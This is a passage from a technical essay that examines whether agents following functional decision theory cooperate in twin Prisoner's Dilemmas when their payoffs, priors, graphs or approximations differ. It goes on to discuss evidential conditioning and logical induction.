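Modal updateless decision theory does imply a cut-off, because it uses only each agent's ranking of the outcomes. Raising *k* doesn't change Bob's ranking until *k* reaches $999,000, so two agents who use this theory and match in every other respect cooperate up to that point. The result doesn't carry over directly to FDT, because FDT uses expected utilities, which depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their ranking.

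### The guard and the inmate

Even a difference in payoffs that matters to nobody's choice can give two agents separate variables. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, another forum post, shows this with a game between clones. Someone makes an exact copy of an agent whose choices are fully determined by her reasoning, and then assigns one of the pair at random to be a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns her own role and can't communicate with the other. They then play this Prisoner's Dilemma:

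| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard always gets one point more than the inmate would get in the same position. The clones start with the same prior and graph but have now made different observations, so each has her own decision variable. The guard sets only her own. If she gives the inmate a probability *q* of cooperating, her expected payoff is 8*q* − 4 from cooperating and 6*q* from defecting. Defection is better by 4 − 2*q*, which is always at least 2. The inmate's calculation gives the same difference, so both defect and each ends up 4 points worse off than if both had cooperated.

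The post considers the objection that its graph leaves out some dependence between the two variables. It replies that a function can consistently recommend one act to guards and another to inmates, so neither variable can be downstream of the other. This is not enough, because it shows only that some functions treat the two roles differently. FDT's outputs for a guard and for an inmate are both fixed mathematical facts, and the question is whether one would change if the other did. The post argues more convincingly that a common computation behind both variables would not help, for the same reason that a common subroutine did not help Ann and Bob.

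The extra point should not matter. Adding the same number to all of an agent's utilities doesn't change her preferences, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number. If Bob records his utilities in cents instead of dollars, he makes the same choices. Yet on the strict reading his *P* differs from Ann's, because *P* contains the numbers.

Proponents of FDT can fix this part of the problem fairly easily by putting all utility functions on a standard scale before comparing them. A valid record of Ann's reasoning stays valid if we multiply every utility in it by 100, because expected utility is a weighted average. But standardising the scale doesn't solve the problem with *k*. Rescaling can't turn Ann's payoffs into those of a Bob who dislikes cooperating, because his distaste lowers only two of his four payoffs.

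The post's title refers to a standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set themselves. They criticize causal decision theory because, by its own reasoning, agents should stop using it as soon as they can. An agent who knew she was about to be cloned for the guard and inmate game would prefer the rule "cooperate in either role", and so would advise herself not to use FDT as the formula defines it.

### Choosing for both roles at once

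A footnote in the FDT paper already contains one fix. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act, and they mention that this makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents. A reader named Menotim pointed out the footnote to the post's author, who accepted that this version solves the problem.

Updateless decision theory went through the same change, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a coin toss. An agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. She gets that amount if a simulation shows that she would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. In the original version of the theory, she chooses an act for the side she has seen. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her simulated counterpart would ask for $20, asking for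 $20 is worth $2 on average and asking for $10 is worth $9, so she asks for $10. In the revised version, she compares whole policies and chooses "always ask for $20", which pays $20. "Always ask for $10" pays $10, and the two policies that ask for different amounts depending on the coin pay nothing.

In the guard and inmate game there are four policies. If the agent is equally likely to get either role, their average payoffs are:

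| Policy | Payoff as guard | Payoff as inmate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

She cooperates in both roles. But comparing policies would not be enough if she used her knowledge of her role to evaluate them. A guard who counted only her own payoff would prefer "cooperate only as inmate", which gives her 6, and an inmate would prefer "cooperate only as guard", so each would defect. Comparing policies works because the agent ignores what she has learned about her role when she evaluates them. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite clear whether FDT does this. Their general formula for expected utility accounts for the observation *x*, but the formula for FDT uses *x* only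 to name the variable. The post assumes that FDT ignores the observation here and says that FDT's problems would be much worse otherwise.

Choosing a policy handles differences in what two agents have observed, but not Bob's distaste for cooperating, which is part of his utility function and therefore of *P*. Ann's policy variable is indexed by her *P* and Bob's by his, so the two variables are still separate. To handle differences in taste as well, we would have to treat an agent's tastes as something she learns, and have her choose a policy as if she did not yet know whether she was Ann or Bob.

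*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests something close to this, and compares it to the work of the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Both of them imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what place they would have in it. Behind such a veil, the game is symmetrical again, and each player sees that the other is choosing the same policy. For Ann and Bob, with equal chances of being either, the average payoffs are:

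| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 − *k*/2 |
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects | $500,500 |
| Ann defects, Bob cooperates | $500,500 − *k*/2 |
| Both defect | $1,000 |

Under this repair, mutual cooperation is best as long as *k* is below $999,000. The cut-off is the same as for a perfect link, because in both cases Bob's cooperation has to be worth more than it costs him. Above the cut-off, the best policy is less attractive: Ann cooperates while Bob defects, which gives Bob $1,001,000 and Ann nothing. If Ann wanted only money for herself, she would not accept this policy once she knew she was Ann. The repair gets her to cooperate by making her care about Bob's payoff as much as her own.

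Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* anticipated this. An agent whose values narrow with each observation might decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return her values to an earlier state. Dai notes that if she returns them to their state before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. FDT was supposed to show that selfish agents have reason to cooperate in the twin dilemma, and an argument that works only for unselfish agents would be much less surprising.

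The repair also assumes that Ann gives some probability to having been Bob. The clones were once ignorant of their roles, but Ann has always been Ann. With these payoffs, she cooperates if she thinks the chance that she might have been Bob was more than 1 in 1,001, and defects if she thinks it was zero. The same forum post makes a similar point about players with unequal computing power. The veil would work for them only if they gave enough prior probability to playing the other side, and the post says it is not obvious that they would. Both players would also have to reason this way, because if only Ann does, Bob can defect against her.

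Finally, averaging the payoffs requires a common scale for Ann's and Bob's utilities. Both are in dollars here, which hides the assumption. If we divide Bob's utilities by 2,000, his own choices don't change, but Ann's cooperation then appears to give him 500 and cost her 1,000, so the best policy has her defect. We could standardise each agent's scale separately, but different standards could produce different answers, and FDT does not supply a standard for comparing one person's utilities with another's.

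Results in this area mostly concern symmetrical games. *SUDT*, a post that presents a simplified updateless theory, says that very symmetric games are the only ones its author has any idea how to solve. In 2023, Dai still found game theory for updateless agents more confusing than anything causal decision theorists have to deal with, and listed it among problems for which he knew of no definitive solution.

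### Making utility an input

The other repair treats an agent's goals as one of the inputs to her decision function. Ann and Bob then compute the same function with different goals. If Ann imagines the function itself giving a different output, perhaps Bob's choice should change along with hers.

But Ann's decision variable covers only her own inputs, and Bob's output comes from similar but different ones. To cover both agents with one variable, Ann would have to set the whole function, choosing an act for every possible set of goals, beliefs and observations. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* represents updateless decision theory in roughly this way, with a single node for a very large table of situations and acts.

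If Ann uses her own utility function to choose the table, she will pick the one where agents with her tastes defect and agents with Bob's tastes cooperate, which would give her $1,001,000. Bob, choosing by his, will pick the table with the opposite entries. Each then follows the entry for their own tastes, so both defect and get $1,000 each. They have also set what was supposed to be a single variable to two different values.

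We could allow only tables that give the same act to everyone in the same game, whatever they want. Ann and a Bob with a small *k* would then both choose "cooperate". But this rule is too strict for other decisions. In the smoking lesion problem, it would forbid the obvious table on which people smoke if they like it and refrain if they don't.

A more flexible rule would set a cut-off, so that a player cooperates only if their distaste for cooperating, *k*, is below it. The players could then choose the cut-off. Suppose Bob's *k* is $1. Ann would choose any cut-off above $1, so that both of them cooperate. Bob would choose a cut-off of exactly $1, so that Ann cooperates but he doesn't, and he would get $1,001,000 instead of $999,999. He has the same incentive for every *k* above zero. To remove it, he would have to choose the cut-off without knowing his own *k*, which again requires him to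 reason as if he might have been Ann.

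## What happens when they start from different beliefs or approximate the theory differently?

Suppose Ann and Bob want exactly the same things, but Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.30 and Bob gives it 0.31. The weather doesn't affect their Prisoner's Dilemma. But the name of each decision variable contains the agent's whole prior, so on the strict reading they have separate variables. If no arrow links the two variables, both defect, and each gets $999,000 less than if both had cooperated.

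The examples in the FDT paper don't show this. Yudkowsky and Soares give their agents the simplest models that capture each dilemma, and they note that realistic models would contain a variable for every belief. Twins can easily have the same prior in a model that covers only their two acts and the payoffs, but probably no two people have the same prior in a realistic model.

### Ignoring irrelevant beliefs

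Ignoring any difference between priors that doesn't alter the output would let Ann and Bob share a variable, because Ann's function returns the same act whether it receives 0.30 or 0.31. But this is the criterion of matching outputs again, and it also groups together agents whose outputs merely coincide. For example, if Bob cooperates only because he wrongly believes that the experimenter will fine defectors $2,000,000, he would still cooperate if Ann's function returned "defect".

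The rule is also circular, because Ann's output depends on whether she shares a variable with Bob. Suppose they share one exactly when their outputs match, and consider three different Bobs:

| Bob | If they have separate variables | If they share a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons as Ann does | Both defect: match | Both cooperate: match |
| Always cooperates | Ann defects: no match | Ann cooperates: match |
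| Always defects | Ann defects: match | Ann cooperates: no match |

With the first Bob, only a shared variable is consistent with the rule, which is the result proponents of FDT want. With the second, shared and separate variables are both consistent, but a shared variable costs Ann $1,000 because she wrongly imagines that he would defect if she did. With the third, neither is consistent. If the variables are separate, the outputs match, so Ann and Bob should share one, but if they share one, the outputs differ, so the variables should be separate.

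A better rule would ignore beliefs that make no difference to the calculation. This extends the relabelling proof used for the red and blue rooms. Ann takes a record of her reasoning and changes the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.31 and the probability of no rain from 0.70 to 0.69. Her payoff is the same in either weather, so every total in the record stays correct. The record now describes Bob's reasoning and ends in the same act, which gives Ann a proof that the match between their outputs is more than a coincidence.

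This rule is harder to apply to beliefs that enter into the calculation. Suppose both players have planned a picnic worth $200 if the day is dry. Ann adds $140 to the expected value of each act and Bob adds $138. Their totals now differ, but the gap between cooperating and defecting does not, so we could also ignore anything that adds the same amount to every option. Now suppose Ann is 99% sure that the experimenter will pay out and Bob is 98% sure. This shrinks the gap by slightly different proportions, so we would need another rule for changes of scale. If they also disagree about how likely the other is to match them, the gaps may differ in ways that no change of scale can remove. A proponent of FDT could keep adding rules, but the remaining cases share only the fact that both calculations end in the same act, and a rule based on that has already failed.

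### Why shared evidence doesn't remove the difference

People with different initial beliefs usually come to agree as they see the same evidence. Suppose Ann begins with a probability of 0.2 for rain and Bob with 0.4. Both then see a forecast that is 100 times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. Ann's probability rises to 0.96 and Bob's to 0.99. A second, independent forecast of the same strength raises both above 0.999.

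Causal decision theorists condition their priors on what they observe, so two of them would now be using almost the same probabilities. But if Ann follows FDT's formula, she leaves *P* unchanged and moves to the variable with the new observation in its name. The *P* in that name is still the prior with 0.2 in it, and the *P* in Bob's is still the prior with 0.4, so their variables remain separate however much evidence they share.

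A case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates why proponents of FDT treat observations this way. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. If she conditions on having arrived, she would compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing once she was in the city, and she wouldn't pay. She therefore can't honestly say before the trip that she would pay, and the driver leaves her behind.

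An agent who follows FDT sets the variable for what she does on arrival, without assuming that she arrives. If the driver is equally likely to err in either direction, her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 if she pays and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if she refuses. She pays, and the driver nearly always rescues her.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that new information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold because she knows that she would take both boxes if she saw a full one, and that the predictor would therefore leave it empty. An agent who always acts as she would have committed to act doesn't need a blindfold. Ann could bring her variable closer to Bob's by replacing her prior with her updated beliefs after each observation, but she would then refuse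 to pay the driver and would need the blindfold too.

Choosing a whole policy accounts for differences in what Ann and Bob have seen, but not for differences in their priors, for the same reason that it didn't account for Bob's distaste for cooperating. We could assume that all agents share the same prior, as in many game theory models, but that is a substantial assumption about every agent Ann might meet, and it isn't part of FDT.

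### When Ann and Bob draw different graphs

The variable's name also includes the dependence graph, so Ann and Bob could agree about everything else and still disagree about how their choices are linked. Suppose Ann's graph has an arrow from her variable to Bob's, with *r*<sub>C</sub> at 0.9 and *r*<sub>D</sub> at 0.1. She expects $900,000 from cooperating and 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 from defecting, so she cooperates. Bob's graph has no link, so he defects because it gains him $1,000 whatever Ann does. Ann gets nothing and Bob gets $1,001,000, although both applied the formula correctly.

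Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that at least one of the graphs is wrong. Their formula requires an accurate graph, and they judge agents only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately. They say that an agent who thinks she is playing checkers when she is playing chess would not show us much about her skill at making decisions.

The outcome counts against Ann's graph but not Bob's. She cooperated and Bob defected, though her graph gave him a 90% chance of cooperating if she cooperated. A single defection could be bad luck, but Bob's graph leads him to defect every time, so *r*<sub>C</sub> should have been 0. Ann did not defect, so *r*<sub>D</sub> is untested, but with *r*<sub>C</sub> at 0 no value of *r*<sub>D</sub> would give her a reason to cooperate.

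But if Bob had used a graph like Ann's, he would have cooperated, and the outcome would have supported her *r*<sub>C</sub>. So whether her graph looks accurate depends on which graph he uses:

| | Bob's graph has a link | Bob's graph has no link |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's graph has a link | $1,000,000 each | Ann $0, Bob $1,001,000 |
| Ann's graph has no link | Ann $1,001,000, Bob $0 | $1,000 each |

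This is the original Prisoner's Dilemma with graphs in place of acts. Whichever graph Bob uses, Ann gets $1,000 more by omitting the link from hers, yet both do far better if both include it than if both omit it. A graph is supposed to describe facts, so Ann isn't meant to choose one for its payoff. If she did, she would have to know whether Bob's choice of graph depends on hers, and she would need another graph to represent that dependence.

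An anonymous correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests that game theorists would get the right answer to problems like these once someone had specified them in enough detail, and that FDT may be a way of clarifying ambiguous games so that standard methods apply. For Ann and Bob, however, the missing detail is how their choices are linked. If the problem states *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub>, only arithmetic remains, but if it only describes the two programs, someone still has to draw the graph. Even a full description of two identical programs turned out to fit more than one graph.

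### When Ann can work out Bob's choice

Suppose Ann has enough computing power to work out what Bob will do before she decides. In FDT, she may still treat his choice as depending on hers. Similarly, an agent who can see the money in a transparent box knows what the predictor predicted, but she still imagines the prediction changing with her choice, because the predictor made it by modelling her decision function.

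How Ann works out Bob's output matters more. If Bob is trying to predict her, she has to ask at some point what her own function returns, and his output still depends on hers. If she can do the whole calculation without mentioning her own function, the result holds whatever her function returns. For example, a Bob with no link in his graph gains $1,000 by defecting however likely Ann is to cooperate, so she can prove that he will defect without knowing anything about her own choice. Both *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> are then 0, and she should defect.

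Ann can't work out an exact twin's choice before she finishes deliberating, because doing so means completing her own deliberation. But suppose Bob runs a smaller program that resembles hers, and she can run all of it before finishing her own. By this test, his choice doesn't depend on hers, even if the two programs work in much the same way. That would be awkward for proponents of FDT who want similar reasoners to cooperate, because similar reasoners often differ in computing power.

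### Two agents who approximate the ideal theory

No real agent can follow FDT's formula exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an agent with a realistic model could not compare every possible act. They study ideal agents because they expect agents with limited resources to have similar strengths and weaknesses. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, which was online by September 2022, argues that this fails in the very dilemma with which they open their paper. The argument concerns updateless decision theory but is meant to apply to FDT too:

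1. The ideal theory amounts to a very large table that gives an act for every situation.
2. Real agents can only approximate this table. They might estimate expected utilities from random samples, simplify their priors, or use rules of thumb when a planning problem is too hard.
3. Two agents will almost certainly do this in different ways. Their approximations are therefore different tables, and each has its own logical variable.
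4. Both approximations depend on the ideal theory, since each amounts to the ideal theory with some errors added. Once we know what the ideal theory recommends, one agent's errors tell us nothing about the other's.
5. The two variables are therefore siblings, with the ideal theory as their common parent, so setting one leaves the other as it was.
6. If the other agent's choice stays fixed, defecting pays more, so both defect.

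This is the same arrangement as the common subroutine that led Ann to defect earlier. The new claim is that it holds for any two agents with limited resources, even if both try to follow the same theory in the same situation.

It is also striking that Ann and Bob gain nothing by becoming more accurate. Suppose each of them does what the ideal theory recommends with the same probability, and that their errors are independent:

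| Chance that each follows the ideal theory | Chance that their acts match | *r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>D</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.998002 | 0 |
| Exactly the same function | 1 | 1 |

The chance of a match rises smoothly towards 1, but the effect of Ann's setting on Bob's choice stays at 0 until the two functions are identical and then jumps to 1. The post therefore calls logical causation "brittle".

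Another forum post, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, defends cooperation between players with limited resources. It concedes that the result could depend on each player's computing power, but assumes that their rationality has a very high limit. Each player knows that "I cooperate and the other player defects" is not a possible outcome, so the only choice is between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

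However, a high limit only makes that outcome rare. If Ann and Bob each follow the ideal theory with probability 0.999 and it recommends cooperation, Ann cooperates and Bob defects in about one game in a thousand. Making the outcome rarer wouldn't help, because Ann holds fixed everything that isn't downstream of her variable when she sets it. She therefore considers the case in which only her own choice changes, however seldom it happens.

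The fourth step is the least secure. The post says it has no great argument for drawing arrows from the ideal theory to the approximations, and no clear account of what causation between logical statements means. It suggests, roughly, that A causes B if we encounter A first when proving things and then use A to prove B. By this standard, the arrows seem doubtful, because an agent who averages a thousand random samples may never work out what the ideal theory recommends. But if we remove them, the two approximations have no link at all, and both agents still defect, since it is enough that no arrow runs from one approximation to the other.

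Such an arrow would exist if Bob took Ann's recommendations and added some errors of his own. His variable would then be downstream of hers, and she would have a reason to cooperate. According to the post, two agents could arguably achieve mutual cooperation this way. This seems right if Bob just acts on what he has copied. But if he also deliberates by setting his own variable, he cuts the arrow from Ann's variable and defects.

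What the predictor approximates also matters in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is merely a good psychologist might work out roughly what the ideal theory recommends without studying Ann. The prediction and Ann's choice would then both depend on the ideal theory but not on each other, and Ann might take both boxes. If the predictor instead approximates Ann's own approximation, the prediction depends on her variable, so she takes one box.

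The post compares FDT with a version of causal decision theory in which an agent counts every perfect physical copy of herself as herself. Two copies would cooperate, since each would regard the other's act as her own. But painting one of their rooms a slightly different colour would make them different agents, and they would defect. FDT is somewhat less fragile, because two programs can match even if the machines that run them do not, but in both theories an agent controls only what is identical to her.

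### Might they be using the same approximation?

Ann could reply that she and Bob may happen to approximate the theory in the same way. According to the post, this works in principle but is far too improbable, since there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference would remove the dependence between their choices.

The payoffs determine how likely a shared variable must be for Ann to cooperate. Let *s* be the probability that Ann and Bob share a variable, and suppose her setting has no effect on him if they don't. Then *r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>D</sub> equals *s*, and with the million-dollar payoffs she cooperates if *s* exceeds 0.001. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *s* must exceed (1 + *p*)/(3 + *p*), where *p* is the chance that an unlinked Bob cooperates. This threshold is between one third and one half.

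*s* can be large even if there are infinitely many possible approximations, because some may be much more common than others. If half of all agents ran the same standard program, and Ann knew she was one of them, she would give Bob a 50% chance of running it too. But the strict reading also requires the two programs to have the same inputs. For a program that estimates utilities from random samples, these include the random numbers, prior, graph and observations.

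The post credits Caspar Oesterheld with a further objection, that agents may need to approximate the theory only in hard cases. Suppose both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases. If the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case, both agents use the same part of the ideal table, and setting that part determines both choices.

The post's reply is that the two agents would have to divide the situations into easy and hard in exactly the same way. If even one situation is easy for Ann and hard for Bob, their tables of easy cases are different logical statements. Each agent would also need to be confident that the other had divided them the same way. An agent with more computing power would presumably follow the ideal theory in more situations. Most important situations in real life are too messy for anyone to follow it exactly.

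Requiring identical divisions seems too strict. Suppose Ann can solve games with up to 100 possible outcomes and Bob can solve games with up to 101. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes, so both can solve it exactly. It would be odd if they had to defect because Bob can solve slightly larger games that they aren't playing.

They could avoid this by giving every situation its own variable. The post calls this a natural *Schelling point*, an answer that people might settle on without communicating. But it objects that situations may vary continuously, and that agents who need to approximate may not know every detail of their situation. However, FDT's formula already has a separate variable for each combination of *P*, *G* and *x*. Two agents who have the same inputs and calculate exactly therefore share the variable for the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever they do elsewhere. This solves the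 problem for them, but it doesn't help Ann and Bob once their beliefs about the weather differ.

Agents might also converge on standard ways of approximating the theory. According to the post, this is plausible, but such standards could make two agents similar without making them identical. Agents with unequal resources would have a reason to depart from any standard. If Ann can draw a million samples and Bob only a thousand, she can match him only by ignoring most of what she could find out.

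All of this assumes that agents begin with the ideal theory and simplify it. They might instead begin with a few basic principles and improve on them. In the post's example, two developers give their AI systems slightly different principles, and the systems grow more capable and perhaps rewrite themselves before they meet in a game. Their reasoning might converge or diverge. An arrow between their decision variables is then even harder to justify, because their approximations needn't come from the same ideal theory.

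### Agents who imagine that they are ideal

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* describes another solution, suggested by Lukas Finnveden. Ann may not know what the ideal theory recommends, but she knows that Bob's approximation depends on it. If she is trying to do what an ideal agent would do, perhaps she should imagine setting the ideal theory's output. Bob's choice would then change too, to the extent that his approximation is accurate. If both reason this way, both cooperate.

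In effect, Ann sets the common parent instead of her own variable. The post expresses doubt that this really affects Bob. If it doesn't, she is only pretending that the link exists, and it isn't clear why she shouldn't defect.

Even if agents may pretend to be ideal, the post argues that cooperation doesn't follow. First suppose that only Ann imagines she is ideal. Bob sets the variable for his own approximation, and Ann's choice doesn't depend on that variable, so he defects. His approximation does depend on the ideal theory, but this doesn't guarantee that an ideal agent could secure his cooperation. An ideal agent facing an approximator is in a different situation from an approximator facing an ideal agent, so the theory's recommendation for one need not affect its recommendation for the other.

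Now suppose that both players imagine they are ideal, and each knows that the other does:

1. Ann pictures an ideal agent playing against Bob, who merely imagines that he is ideal.
2. She expects Bob to picture a game between two ideal agents and therefore to cooperate.
3. Her imagined situation differs from his, so setting her own choice doesn't change what he does.
4. She defects, expecting $1,001,000.
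5. Bob reasons in the same way, and each gets $1,000.

The second step is questionable because, if Bob reasons as Ann does, she should be able to foresee that he will reach the fourth step and defect too. Foreseeing this removes her hope of exploiting him, but it gives her no reason to cooperate because she still treats his choice as fixed. According to the post, a proper formal account of this kind of reasoning might change the result.

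It also considers having Ann ignore whether she is the ideal agent or the approximator, much as the guard ignored her role. But Bob would have to do the same, and both might have to give up some of their computing power or use a worse approximation than they otherwise could.

### Is a close approximation enough?

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares take the opposite view. Their FDT agent expects her twin to defect if she does because the twin runs "(a close approximation of)" her algorithm. They also say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent, the two outputs "should still counterfactually covary". *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* says the claim about the twin appears incorrect, and that nobody explains why a close approximation would be enough. Perhaps the idea is that two approximators are likely enough to be running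 the same theory, but the post calls this highly improbable.

The claim about the predictor is easier to defend. A predictor who approximates Ann begins with Ann and introduces some errors, which is a good reason to draw an arrow from Ann's function to the prediction. The same is true in the puzzle that gives *Cheating Death in Damascus* its title. Death tells a traveller that he is coming for her tomorrow, having already predicted whether she will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He might run a near copy of her decision procedure, or look her up in an appointment book that reliably lists where she will be. The book doesn't run any algorithm, but Levinstein and Soares hold that its contents depend on her algorithm, because it lists Damascus only if her procedure returns "stay".

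This reasoning doesn't apply to the twin. Bob didn't copy his way of reasoning from Ann, and if his function closely approximates hers, then hers approximates his equally closely. An arrow in a dependence graph has to point in one direction, and a symmetric resemblance can't determine which.

The paper defines its twins as having the same knowledge and ranking the four outcomes in the same order, but two agents can fit this definition and still assign different utilities to the outcomes. Levinstein and Soares include utilities among an algorithm's inputs, along with probabilities and observations, and their guarantee that copies will make the same choice covers only copies that receive the same input. If the twins' utilities differ even slightly, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

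A reader of *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* responds that the post takes the supposed rules for logical variables "a little too seriously". The reader argues that people add these variables to a causal model to get a practical account of what happens when they make decisions. On this view, different agents can reasonably build different models depending on what they care about, and they don't have to derive the right one from the history of their software. Ann may therefore represent herself and Bob with a single variable if that gives her a useful model, even if their programs differ in many details.

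This is a reasonable description of how people build models. An engineer might represent a thousand nearly identical bolts with one variable, which is right if the bolts behave alike when she changes the load. She can test that by changing the load, but Ann can't test what Bob would do if her function returned something else. Ann also can't simply pick the most useful graph, because she would need to know whether Bob's graph would change with hers. If Bob's graph stays fixed, she gets $1,000 more by leaving out the link, whichever graph he has. But each of them gets $999,000 more if both graphs include the link than if neither does.

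## Can the two choices be linked in some other way?

When Ann sets her decision variable, she cuts it off from whatever it has in common with Bob's. She could keep that connection by conditioning on her function's output instead of setting it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this option in a footnote, as an evidential version of FDT:

$$\underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ E\big(V \mid \mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{x})=a\big)$$

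This version needs no dependence graph. *r*<sub>C</sub> is now the ordinary conditional probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann's function returns "cooperate", and *r*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that he cooperates given that it returns "defect". Both come from Ann's prior, and it no longer matters whether Bob's variable has the same name as hers.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* recommends this version because it allows for degrees of similarity. Suppose again that Ann and Bob each follow the ideal theory with probability *q* and make independent errors, and that Ann thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. Then *r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>D</sub> is (2*q* − 1)², which is 0.64 when *q* is 0.9 and 0.96 when *q* is 0.99. When Ann intervened, the difference was 0 for both values of *q*. With the million-dollar payoffs, she needs a difference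 of only 0.001, so she cooperates if *q* is above about 0.52. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *q* must be above about 0.83.

Bob's distaste for cooperating no longer breaks the link either. If the difference is 0.64 for him too, he cooperates as long as his distaste, *k*, is below $639,000. But if *k* is $700,000, he defects, and if Ann can work this out, her *r*<sub>C</sub> falls to 0, because the probabilities have to fit what Bob actually does.

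The post acknowledges that correlated agents may still fail to cooperate. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, so an agent with little computing power might consider only what her act causes, in which case she would defect. Two AI systems that began with different principles might also be only weakly correlated. The post assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, which someone who prefers interventions need not accept. It does not claim that conditioning is better by some neutral standard.

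### Conditioning on a false sentence

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If Ann's function returns "cooperate", ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 0 to its returning "defect", so *r*<sub>D</sub> is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares set the evidential version aside because they had no definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical sentences.

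Ann hasn't worked out her function's output yet, so she could give both outputs a positive probability. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a way to assign probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They treat a probability as a price in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. A slow process keeps proving theorems while traders buy and sell shares. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices from which no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

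Suppose the market prices both "Ann's program cooperates" and "Ann's program defects" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will eventually owe $1, whichever sentence turns out to be true. If the market kept making this mistake, the trader could keep profiting without knowing anything about Ann, so the prices of such pairs must eventually add up to $1. Prices also come to reflect connections between programs, such as one program always returning 0 when another reports an error, before anyone has run either program. Over a long series of games, they could similarly come to reflect a tendency for Bob's program to do what Ann's does.

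Some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation, so the market cannot rely only on proofs to decide when to pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the framework instead takes into account every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the logical rules for "not", "and" and "or", which lets unprovable sentences have positive probabilities.

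With such prices, *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> are defined while Ann's choice is unsettled. The difficulty returns once the price of "Ann defects" reaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues define every probability conditional on such a sentence as 1, and mention explosion as a possible justification. "Bob cooperates" and "Bob defects" then both have probability 1 given that Ann defects. If Ann set *r*<sub>D</sub> to 1, she would expect $1,001,000 from defecting, so being certain that she will cooperate would give her a reason to defect. She could instead ignore any act with probability 0, as evidential decision theorists usually do. But then she would do whatever she was already certain she would do, even if that meant taking $1 when she could have had $100.

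Conditioning on a sentence priced just above 0 is not much safer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. But if the sentence contradicts the axioms, then once the contradiction is discovered, no consistent world remains in which a trader could profit, so the result counts as a logical inductor whatever its prices are.

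"Logical Induction" lists questions about impossible suppositions as an open problem. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, the mathematician might have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, logic has also permitted the answer that 1 = 2. The paper says the first answer seems more reasonable, but its framework doesn't explain how to keep giving it. Soares co-wrote both this paper and the FDT paper, which appeared a year later and still described a definition of logical counterfactuals as missing.

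The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Someone could set every probability to 0 on the 23rd day and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because errors on a finite number of days don't violate the criterion. The criterion therefore doesn't restrict the *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> that Ann uses on the day she meets Bob. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and Ann has no obvious way to focus it on a particular question, such as what Bob will do.

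Two agents can therefore disagree about how their choices are linked. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is 82% likely to cooperate if she cooperates and 18% likely if she defects, while Bob thinks Ann is 50% likely to cooperate whatever he does. Ann cooperates, Bob defects, and she gets nothing. Playing many games might bring their estimates closer, but if Ann cooperates every time, she never sees what Bob does when she defects.

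### Which costs of evidential reasoning remain?

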